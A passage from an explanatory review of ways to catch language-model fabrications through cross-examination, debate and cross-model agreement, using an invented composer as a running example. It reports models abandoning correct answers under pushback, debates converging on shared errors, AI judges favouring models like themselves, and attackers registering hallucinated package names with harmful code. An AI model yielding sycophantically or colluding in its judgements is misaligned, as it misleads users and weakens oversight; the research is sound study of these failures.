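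The Hera claim differs from a claim about Tindeskog because the examinee did know about Hymenaeus. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that a model makes even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly from errors that persist however one asks, and links the persistent errors to missing knowledge. Cross-examination can bring out knowledge that the examinee has, but no model knows a true birth year for Tindeskog. The examiner can only hope that the examinee's invented answers contradict each other or that it declines to answer. Cohen and colleagues didn't test questions about nonexistent entities, so their results don't show how often either would happen.

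### Later examiners

More recent systems change who asks the questions, what the questions cover or how the answers are judged. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) checks a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question. It breaks the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and uses them to write yes-or-no questions with expected answers. Finally, it compares the model's replies with the expected answers.

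For example, the statement that Tindeskog studied under Reinecke could lead to the question "Did Tindeskog study in Leipzig?", with an expected answer of yes. Writing down the expected answer beforehand makes the verdict depend less on the examiner's judgement. But the method only tests whether the answers match the explanation, which may itself be false. An examinee that agreed with everything would pass whenever the expected answer was yes.

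*PICon* (2026) comes closest to questioning an invented biography. It tests AI personas, which are models playing the part of a person. The questioner is told to assume that the identity is fabricated and to look for contradictions, claims about things that don't exist, and signs such as vagueness. It must also press for names, so if the persona says it has a degree, the questioner should eventually ask for the institution, thesis title and supervisor.

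The same approach would suit Tindeskog. The examiner could ask for the theatre where *Isbruden* opened, the conductor, the publisher of the score and the library that holds it. Each name can be looked up, so a consistent story is no longer enough. An examiner that assumes fabrication may also reject true claims about obscure people, whose theatres and publishers have left few records.

An examiner from a different model family might have information that the examinee lacks. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) applies this reasoning to news summaries. Qwen-Plus breaks a summary into claims and rewrites it, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat vote on whether the claims are supported. The designers kept Qwen-Plus off the jury so that it wouldn't judge its own work, and they chose jurors from two families because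 models from the same family may accept the same unsupported claims. Testing whether a different family helps in cross-examination would require holding the examinee's claims fixed and comparing examiners of similar ability from the examinee's family and from others. Cohen and colleagues' three pairings don't allow that comparison.

They also suggested training the examiner to ask better questions. *MARCH* (2026) trains a multi-agent self-check with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The paper notes that such training is hard in specialised fields because expert-labelled answers are scarce. Nonexistent entities would avoid this problem, since a developer who invents a composer knows that any detail about the composer's life is false. The training would also need many obscure but real people, or the examiner might learn to reject any unfamiliar name.

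Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, did without an examiner's verdict. They used prepared prompts to continue each conversation until the model had given 20 answers. A probe, trained on labelled answers, read the model's hidden states and scored how suspect each answer was. Their measure, SpikeScore, looks for the sharpest jump in these scores:

SpikeScore = max |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

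Here Sₖ is the score of answer k, and the maximum is over all runs of three consecutive answers. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give |0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2| = 0.2, while scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3. A large value means one answer looked far more or less suspect than those around it, as might happen when a model changes its position and then changes back.

On average, conversations that began with a false answer had more than twice the SpikeScore of those that began with a true one. Deng and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on five others. For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.79, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for semantic entropy. These are useful gains for small models on questions with definite answers. A model that steadily elaborated on the same invented biography for 20 turns might not produce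 a spike.

### Retreat under questioning

A model may also give up a true claim when challenged, so backing down is evidence of an error only if it happens more often for false claims than for true ones.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon right answers. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option and asked the question again. They did not tell the model that a person disagreed with its answer.

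| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them easier to sway. An argument for a specific wrong answer is also stronger pressure than a neutral question. Still, the figures show how many false alarms an argumentative examiner could cause. Suppose GPT-5.1 abandoned 60% of its false claims and 23% of its true ones, and 800 of 1,000 claims were true. It would abandon 120 false claims and 184 true ones, so about 60% of the alarms would concern true claims. (The 60% rate for false claims is an assumption.)

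Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. Quoting an examinee's earlier answers back to it may have a similar effect. When Nikeghbal and colleagues had models challenge one another, which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in the results, while the source of the argument explained only 12%. If this holds for cross-examination, what a retreat means depends mainly on which model is being examined.

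Very small models may be more likely to drop a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model, when challenged, switched from right to wrong answers 42% and 43% of the time, but from wrong to right only 12.5% and 14% of the time. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow and disappears at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Neither comparison includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which would be equally useful warnings to someone checking a claim.

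A model can also drop an answer without offering a new one. In a comparison of emotional and simple pushback, counting such replies along with switches reversed the result for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the examinee changes Tindeskog's birth year from 1874 to 1868, it has only replaced one fabrication with another, but if it says that he may never have existed, it has reached the right answer.

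Whether a model gives way also depends on the form of the challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 trials with eleven frontier models. To separate the effect of pressure from ordinary variation, they compared each reply to a challenge with a control in which the challenge was deleted. Models that often gave way when someone asserted the opposite answer did not necessarily do so when someone merely questioned their answer, so an examinee's record under one kind of challenge is a poor guide to how it will respond to the other.

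They also found that pressure shifts answers to yes-or-no questions towards "no". An examiner that relies on such questions could mistake this shift for a contradiction. Where a question had a true answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Reading the examinee's reasoning might help distinguish these cases in mathematics, but a model can't derive a fact such as a composer's birth year by reasoning.

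An examiner's questions can themselves cause a model to contradict itself. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), an automated questioner learned to make models change their answers. In one pattern, it repeated the model's answer, proposed an alternative and asked, for example, whether the model was trying to trick it. If the model changed its answer, the next message quoted both answers and called them inconsistent. An examiner that did this with Grieg's birth year could produce a contradiction about a fact the examinee would otherwise state correctly. The examiner should therefore ask for new details before it proposes any alternative.

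### Questions that accept the claim

An examiner's question about which of Tindeskog's operas came first assumes that he existed and wrote operas. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models struggled to identify or refute false assumptions in a question. It also cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question assumed them more strongly.

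Such questions could make the examinee more likely to supply a detail, and after six or seven fluent answers, the examiner may start to treat the composer as real. None of the three stages of Cohen and colleagues' procedure requires a question about whether the subject exists, and their question sets gave little reason to include one.

The examiner should first ask whether the subject of the claim exists, ideally in a session that doesn't include the original claim. Jung and Gonen's results support this, since models abstained more often when asked whether an invented thing existed than when asked what its name referred to. The examiner could also ask the same questions about a composer it has just made up. If the examinee gives a birth year for that composer too, its answers about Tindeskog deserve little trust.

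### Debate between models

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, usually used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. The aim is to produce a better answer rather than to judge an existing one, and no model acts as examiner.

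Debate raised accuracy on 100 MMLU questions from 63.9% to 71.1%, although the margin of error was nearly 5 points on each figure. On biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, it raised the score from 66.0% to 73.8%. When a single copy reflected on its own answer, it scored 68.3% on the biographies and only 57.7% on MMLU.

The biography score is a poor measure of fabrication. Du and colleagues took a list of facts about each person from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT judge whether the generated biography was consistent with each one. They ignored facts when ChatGPT was uncertain. If a biography included an invented prize that wasn't on the list, the score didn't change. The subjects were also all real, well-known people.

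The copies readily changed their answers about facts on which their first answers differed, but were hard to persuade when they had all given the same answer. Du and colleagues suggest that ease of persuasion could therefore be used to measure confidence. This measure would have the same weakness as repeated sampling, since a model that gives the same wrong year every time would presumably also be hard to persuade. Instructions that made the models less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates still ended with every model confidently giving the same wrong answer.

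Once models have read each other's answers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between answers given separately. Suppose two models each guess Tindeskog's birth year at random from the same 40 years. Their first answers match 2.5% of the time. If discussion settles half of their disagreements, their final answers match about 51% of the time. If models that know a composer's birth year agree 90% of the time at first, similar discussion would raise that to 95%. Discussion therefore lowers the likelihood ratio for agreement from 36 to about 1.9.

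Later experiments found that debate often turns disagreement into shared error. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which the models' first answers differed. By the third round, the models all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 24%. Comparing only the final answers would have missed these errors, all of which could have been flagged by comparing the first answers.

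More rounds don't reliably improve accuracy either. The table shows results from *Debate or Vote* (2025) for a group of Qwen2.5 7B models.

| Task | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 82.3% | 83.4% |

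Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), researchers read 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to models that reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate, but the method for choosing the final answer did not select it.

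A model that joins a majority may still represent the facts internally as it did before. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used statements that depend on an unstated intermediate fact and measured the models' internal activity after they had yielded to other models. In three of four models, the original intermediate fact was still more prominent in that activity than a control. The researchers describe this as evidence about what a model represents, not what it believes. But it does mean that counting the models that state an answer at the end of a debate can overstate how far they agree.

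Keeping the models from reading each other's answers can limit these effects. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives an "Advocate" and a "Challenger" the same claim and the same source passages. The Advocate looks for the strongest case the evidence allows, and the Challenger looks for counterevidence and missing context without seeing the Advocate's reply. Both are told not to invent an opposing position or treat agreement between the roles as a sign of truth. Both must also quote the passages they rely on, which neither could do for Tindeskog's birth year unless a source had already repeated the fabrication.

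## Experiments with invented concepts and nonexistent names

The cross-examination experiments used claims about real things, so models could agree because they knew the true answer. A composer who never existed has no true birth year, so if two models give the same one, the match must come from luck or something the models share. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for such matches by having language models write exam questions about made-up concepts, then testing whether other models chose the answers that the question-writing models had marked as correct.

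### Exam questions about made-up concepts

Zhou and colleagues gave a model a subject, such as physics, and told it to write a hard multiple-choice question about an invented concept as if the concept were real, and to mark one of the four options as correct. They call this a direct question. For a context question, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph about an invented concept and then a question that the paragraph would answer.

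In a new session, the answering model received the question and the four options in shuffled order, but not the paragraph, and had to reply with a letter.

One context question, written by Llama 3 8B, concerned the "Fractal Permeability of QuarkNodes", supposedly the rate at which entangled particles exchange information. The question stated that this rate was directly proportional to the square of a particle's angular momentum, and asked how it was related to energy density. The options were, in shortened form:

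- A. directly proportional
- B. independent
- C. inversely proportional
- D. inversely proportional to the square

Llama marked A as correct. The quantity in the question does not exist, so no fact about physics supports A. But the question already uses the phrase "directly proportional", which might lead a guesser to choose A too.

The experiment used 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, all now long out of date. Each wrote 20 direct and 20 context questions in each of 17 college subjects, for a total of 8,840 questions. On average, models chose the marked option on 54% of direct questions and 86% of context questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some pairs of models reached 96% on context questions, and no pair fell to 25% on either type.

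Models usually did best on direct questions written by themselves or by a model from the same family. The writer mattered less on context questions, where GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B did slightly better than the rest on questions from almost every writer. A verifier from another family would therefore have given some protection against matching answers on direct questions, but little on context questions.

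Zhou and colleagues also tried questions about the plots of imaginary stories, which resemble details of a composer's life more than physics definitions do. One asked what message was hidden in an antique locket that Sarah found in the basement. The options were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and an apology, and the marked answer was the secret code. Models chose the marked answer 54% of the time on direct questions and 58% when the writer had composed the story first, so the large advantage of context questions did not carry over to fiction.

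### Clues in the options

To see how well people could do by guessing from the wording, three AI researchers answered 340 of the questions themselves. They found clues in some of them. In a question about a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", only the option marked correct repeated the invented word. When a question described a concept favourably, the researchers could often rule out options that sounded negative. But they did worse than every model, especially on context questions.

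Zhou and colleagues then tested two simple rules. One picks the longest option, and the other picks the option with the lowest perplexity as a reply to the question, measured with one of four open models.

| How the answer is chosen | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% |
| Longest option | slightly above 25% | over 50% for most question writers |
| Option with lowest perplexity | about 33% | about 50% |
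| By the 13 models | 54% | 86% |

Both rules work much better on context questions, so part of the rise from 54% to 86% probably comes from the way models write options after writing a paragraph. Neither rule comes close to the models' results. The researchers tested the rules one at a time, however, so a model could still be combining several weak clues.

The researchers shuffled the answer options, so their order can't explain the main results. When the researchers restored the original order, match rates generally rose, by as much as 10 points for models answering their own direct questions. Models therefore share some tendencies in where they place the right answer, as well as in how they word it.

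Match rates also rose with the amount of text a model had written. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched its fifth answer more often than its first, and longer questions were easier to match than shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that invented text becomes more predictable to other models as it goes on. If so, a verifier may be more likely to supply details that fit a long biography of Tindeskog if it reads the biography before answering than if it sees only his name.

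### Where the shared answers come from

Five older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, chose the marked option at or only slightly above chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the versions trained to follow instructions, so the effect doesn't require that training. Size doesn't explain it either, since GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters and Mistral has 7 billion. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They could not test this directly because many developers do not release that text.

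Another possible reason for the older models' low scores is that they were poor at multiple-choice questions of any kind, including ones about real physics. In that case, the comparison would show that newer models are better at picking up clues in exam questions, not necessarily that they imagine the same things. Giving all the models real exam questions in the same format would help separate these explanations.

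### Recognising fiction but answering anyway

The answering models were instructed to reply with a letter and were not given the option to abstain. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B still often refused direct questions, regardless of which model had written the questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of direct questions but 87% of context questions. The other models answered nearly all of the context questions.

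Zhou and colleagues' match rates count only answered questions, so a model can have a high match rate even if it often abstains. If a model answers 44% of questions and matches on 54% of those, it matches on 24% of all questions.

The researchers next added a fifth option stating that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. Separately, they showed the models the invented paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. On average, models identified the paragraphs as fiction much more often than they chose the fifth option on questions based on them. A model may therefore recognise an invented concept when asked about it directly, yet answer an exam question about it as if it were real.

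Part of this gap may exist because a full paragraph contains more signs of invention than a short question does, and the researchers did not ask directly whether the concept in the question alone was real. Even so, the result is another reason to ask about existence first rather than rely on a "does not exist" option in a form.

### Why free answers should match less often

Multiple choice makes two models much more likely to agree by chance. If each guesses Tindeskog's birth year at random from the same 40 years, they match only 2.5% of the time. If the first model puts its year in a list with three others, a verifier that picks at random will match it 25% of the time. Any clue in the wording raises that figure.

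The tasks also differ in what the first model does. Zhou and colleagues told the question writers to invent something and then mark a right answer. Models have presumably been trained on many exam papers, and could have learned from them what right answers tend to look like. They might then agree on the marked option without sharing a tendency to invent the same teacher or birth year.

The 86% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often two models would fabricate the same detail when answering an open-ended question. It is more relevant to a checker that gives the verifier a list of possible answers, including the target model's. If a checker asks whether Tindeskog was born in 1859, 1868, 1874 or 1881, agreement on 1874 is weak evidence that the date is correct.

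### Invented software packages

Programming provides a large natural experiment in open invention. Programmers often reuse published code called packages, which they download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with harmful code. Because the registries list every available package, researchers can check thousands of names automatically.

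In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. In 81% of cases, only one model produced the name, even though the 16 included three GPT models and several related versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek.

Models often repeated their own invented names. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. The invented name recurred all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never recurred for 39%. Many of these fabrications would therefore pass a self-consistency check. But most of the distinct names came from only one model, so checking with a second model should help most here.

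Newer models seem to share more of their inventions. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. Of the 2,282 different invented names, 104 came from all five models. These were a small share of the names, but they came up often.

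| Invented names | Different names | Share of names | Mentions | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by all five models | 104 | 4.6% | 2,699 | 42% |
| Produced by one to four models | 2,178 | 95.4% | 3,664 | 58% |

A count of different names gives rare and common inventions equal weight, but someone using these models sees the common ones more often. Of all the models' mentions of invented packages, 42% were of names that all five models had produced at some point in the test. The 81% figure for older models probably overstates how different they would have seemed to a user, since Spracklen and colleagues also found that only the most common names appeared in several models' output.

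Each model answered about 40,000 prompts, and Churilov compared the complete lists of names, so two models could have produced the same name in reply to different questions. The 42% therefore also doesn't measure the chance that a verifier would repeat the fabrication if asked the same question as the target model. The verifier might recommend a real package instead.

He also measured the overlap between pairs of models using the Jaccard index, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.219. For two lists of equal length, that means about 36% of the names on each also appear on the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. The two Claude models had an index of 0.176, one of the lowest, so choosing a verifier from a different developer would not always have reduced the overlap.

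Of the 104 shared names, 54 differed from a registered package's name by one character, and these accounted for 58% of the mentions. Churilov suggests that models learn informal names for packages from the same tutorials, or extend a naming convention too far. For example, the Ember web framework has modules whose names look like package names, but programmers can't install them separately.

Two models can easily make the same mistake when recalling facts about a real person. Their answers may overlap less for Tindeskog, an invented composer, because there is no real birth year to misremember. But both could still guess from the same pattern, such as by claiming that a nineteenth-century Norwegian composer studied in Leipzig.

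Agreement also exposed some mistakes in the reference list. In the data behind an earlier version of the study, all five models had apparently invented the same 139 names. After checking the live registries and the code more carefully, Churilov found that 32 of them were not fabrications. Most were from correct import statements, which used a different name for the package than the registry did. When five models agree on something that a reference list doesn't contain, the list may be incomplete.

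Spracklen and colleagues also gave four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked them whether each name was a valid Python package.

| Model | Recall on its own names | Recall on other models' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Three of the four models recognised most invented names as false, including names they had invented themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to call every name valid. The results depended far more on which model did the checking than on whether that model had invented the name. As with the invented paragraphs, a model may use a false name during a task but reject it when asked whether it exists.

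### Fabricated citations

References to academic papers contain more details than package names, so two models should be less likely to invent the same complete reference. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations across four fields from ten models and searched for the cited papers in three scholarly databases. The prompts asked for references on real topics, and Naser ran each one three times.

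| Where a title appeared | Share matching a real paper |
|---|---|
| In one model's output only | 16.5% |
| In two models' output | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' output | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three replies | 28.6% |
| In at least two of a model's three replies | 88.9% |

When a second model gave the same title, the odds that the paper was real rose from about 1:5 to about 7:1. This strongly supports cross-model agreement as a test of citations, but repetition by the same model was nearly as informative. Citations seem to differ from package names in this respect, since models often repeated their own invented package names.

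About one in eight titles shared by two models had no match, but some of these may be slightly garbled versions of the same real title rather than papers that both models invented. Naser scored each citation by its resemblance to known papers and called it hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100. Of the citations that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and a separate check of 75 citations in that range found 71 real papers. Only 6% of the failed citations had no detectable resemblance to a known paper.

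The table shows how often a shared title was real, but not how often an invented title was shared. These rates could be quite different if models produced many more invented references than real ones. The percentages also depend on the topic. If a user asked for papers about the operas of Halvard Tindeskog, none would exist, so any title that two models shared would be false unless it belonged to a paper about something else.

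A checker should compare whole references rather than their parts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how fabricated references often combine a respected journal or conference with a title that never appeared there, or rearrange surnames from the field into a new list of authors. Two models could easily name the same journal and share an author while inventing different papers. A checker that counted these as two matches would wrongly conclude that the models knew a particular paper, when they only knew the field.

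### Favourite names and familiar phrases

Models also have default names for people they invent. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) asked models for biographies of fictional experts, using 30 prompts for each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds. The most common name from GPT models, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23%.

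If Gemini uses the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies, two replies would both contain it about 86% of the time. Someone who repeated the question might take the name for a settled fact, but a Claude model would probably give a different one. Default names also change between versions, and the rate for Elena Vasquez was down to 6% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates come from requests for fiction, though, and a model asked for Tindeskog's teacher may draw on different names.

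First names overlap more than full names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 44,782 stories by 20 models and found that the same few names, such as Elara and Elias, recur across models. Under ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model chose evenly among 14 names. Because this rate compares characters within one model's stories, it doesn't show how often two models would agree.

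A name that one model produces by default can also spread to other models. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research repository, that cited nonexistent journals and gave false publication dates. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Training a new model on such records could lead it to describe her as a real scientist. Models from several families might then agree that she exists because they were trained on the same false records, just as they might all repeat a misprinted birth year.

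Evidence from longer pieces of writing seems to show much more agreement. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They converted the replies to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them. The average similarity between replies from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

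Those figures are hard to interpret as agreement. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that replies to the same prompt typically had an embedding similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Two biographies of Tindeskog would probably also score highly if one gave his birth year as 1874 and the other as 1861, because nearly everything else would be alike. Embedding similarity is therefore poorly suited to detecting contradictory dates.

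Counting the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared it to a river. Two replies chosen at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time, about the same as the chance that two guessing models would both call Tindeskog Norwegian in the earlier example. Time was one of the more predictable of the twelve topics they tested. Over all twelve, the most common idea appeared in 39% of replies. Asking for a startling image, or for something other models would not write, reduced this to about 20%, although part of the drop came from replies that were harder to classify.

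The river is also a very old human metaphor, and neither study includes comparable answers from people. But a checker looks at whether answers match, whatever the reason. Models trained on human writing are likely to agree when that writing contains one obvious answer.

### When some models abstain

None of these experiments directly measures how often two models would invent the same facts about Tindeskog. *HalluLens* (2025) comes closer, with questions about made-up animals, plants, medicines, businesses, events and products, such as a request for more information about an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". But the benchmark scores whether a model accepts the invented thing as real and does not compare the details that different models supply. A search of recent work found no test that gave several models the same nonexistent entity and counted how often their invented details matched.

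Jung and Gonen already have much of the material for such a test, since they asked many models about the same invented names. Their train-crash example had three different locations but one repeated year, which suggests the result would depend heavily on which detail a researcher counted.

When asked what an invented name referred to, Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained 69% of the time and Gemma 3 12B only 14%. If a checker asks both about the invented name Tindeskog, Gemini will probably abstain while Gemma makes up an answer. A majority vote that included several models like Gemma would discard Gemini's correct response. The checker should treat an abstention as evidence against the claim rather than as a missing answer.

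The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same model abstains on real subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini abstains on 2% of questions about famous composers and 50% of questions about obscure ones. If someone claims that Tindeskog was famous, an abstention multiplies the odds that he was invented, rather than real and famous, by 69/2, or about 35. If they claim only that he was an obscure provincial composer, the factor is 69/50, or about 1.4. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstain more on invented names also tend to abstain more on rare real ones, which suggests that abstentions are often weak evidence about obscure subjects.

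A second abstention adds less if both models abstain for the same reason, such as a spelling that neither has seen. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the frequency of refusals on direct questions depended mostly on the answering model and little on the model that wrote the question. A model that refuses nearly everything unfamiliar will also refuse questions about Tindeskog, so its refusal reveals little about him.

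Anyone who plans to treat abstentions as a warning can first test whether a verifier abstains more often on invented names than on real ones. They could give each verifier the names of 50 obscure Norwegian composers from a printed reference work, mixed with 50 invented names, and ask whether each person existed. A verifier that abstains on 20 invented names and 2 real ones would be much more useful than one that abstains on 35 invented names and 30 real ones, even though it abstains less often. The questions should contain only the name and occupation, since Claude 3 Opus was about twice as likely to answer when the question came from a longer invented text.

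If one verifier abstains and two others give 1861 and 1881, the abstention and the disagreement together are a good reason not to trust the chatbot's 1874. Tindeskog might still have been a real composer whom none of the models had learned about. Someone would have to look in a library catalogue or a parish register to settle that.

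## Surveys of shared errors across many models

Public leaderboards store hundreds of models' answers to the same exam questions. Researchers have used these answers to count how often two models make the same mistake, on a much larger scale than the experiments with invented names. But the exam questions cover real subjects such as law and physics, so the results apply only indirectly to questions about invented people, such as a composer who never existed.

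### How often two wrong models agree

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Most questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard had ten options, while those on Stanford's HELM had four.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
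|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random choice would predict.

These match rates are collision probabilities, so dividing 1 by each rate gives the number of equally likely wrong options that would produce it. For HELM, that number is about 1.7, though each question has three wrong options. For Hugging Face, it is about 2.4, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give about eight. Adding options therefore protects against false agreement less than one might expect, because models seem to rarely choose many of the extra options.

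Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 HELM questions and chose different wrong options on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related, so someone choosing a verifier would have had no reason to avoid this pair.

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found the same pattern in 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. The median excess was 13 standard deviations, partly because a typical pair shared about 4,600 errors, and with that many, even a modest excess is many standard deviations above chance.

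Some of the agreement may come from the answer options themselves. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, and asked each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, the model picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and asked the model to choose from the options alone, its choices were still very uneven. If the same options attract other models, exam results overstate how often models would match when writing their own answers.

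### Developer, accuracy and difficulty

Kim and colleagues then estimated how the match rate varied with the models' characteristics. The table shows the estimated change in percentage points. The last row combines their separate estimates for each model's accuracy and for the two accuracies together.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
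| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Shared errors were more strongly associated with a shared company or architecture on Hugging Face, but with accuracy on HELM, which includes many commercial models. The two best models from different companies may therefore be less independent than the company names suggest.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would reach:

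κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, but a simpler version uses only their choices. Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly across the nine wrong options, they would choose the same option 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 9 = 64.4% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is (0.75 − 0.644) ÷ (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30.

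The researchers compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks, more accurate models had a higher κ, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

Similarity also affects a verifier that marks another model's answer instead of writing its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted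 for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method counted a wrong answer as correct whenever both models gave it, so it overrated less accurate models. Similarly, a verifier that would have guessed 1874 for Tindeskog's birth year will probably accept 1874 from another model.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such results show that models are unusually alike. Even two independent models will both fail on hard questions and both succeed on easy ones, so their errors will coincide more often than their overall accuracies predict. When the researchers fitted a statistical model in which each answer option has its own difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of language models it became slightly negative.

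But that result depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, because the analysis treated questions that all of them got wrong as simply difficult. Their similarity emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

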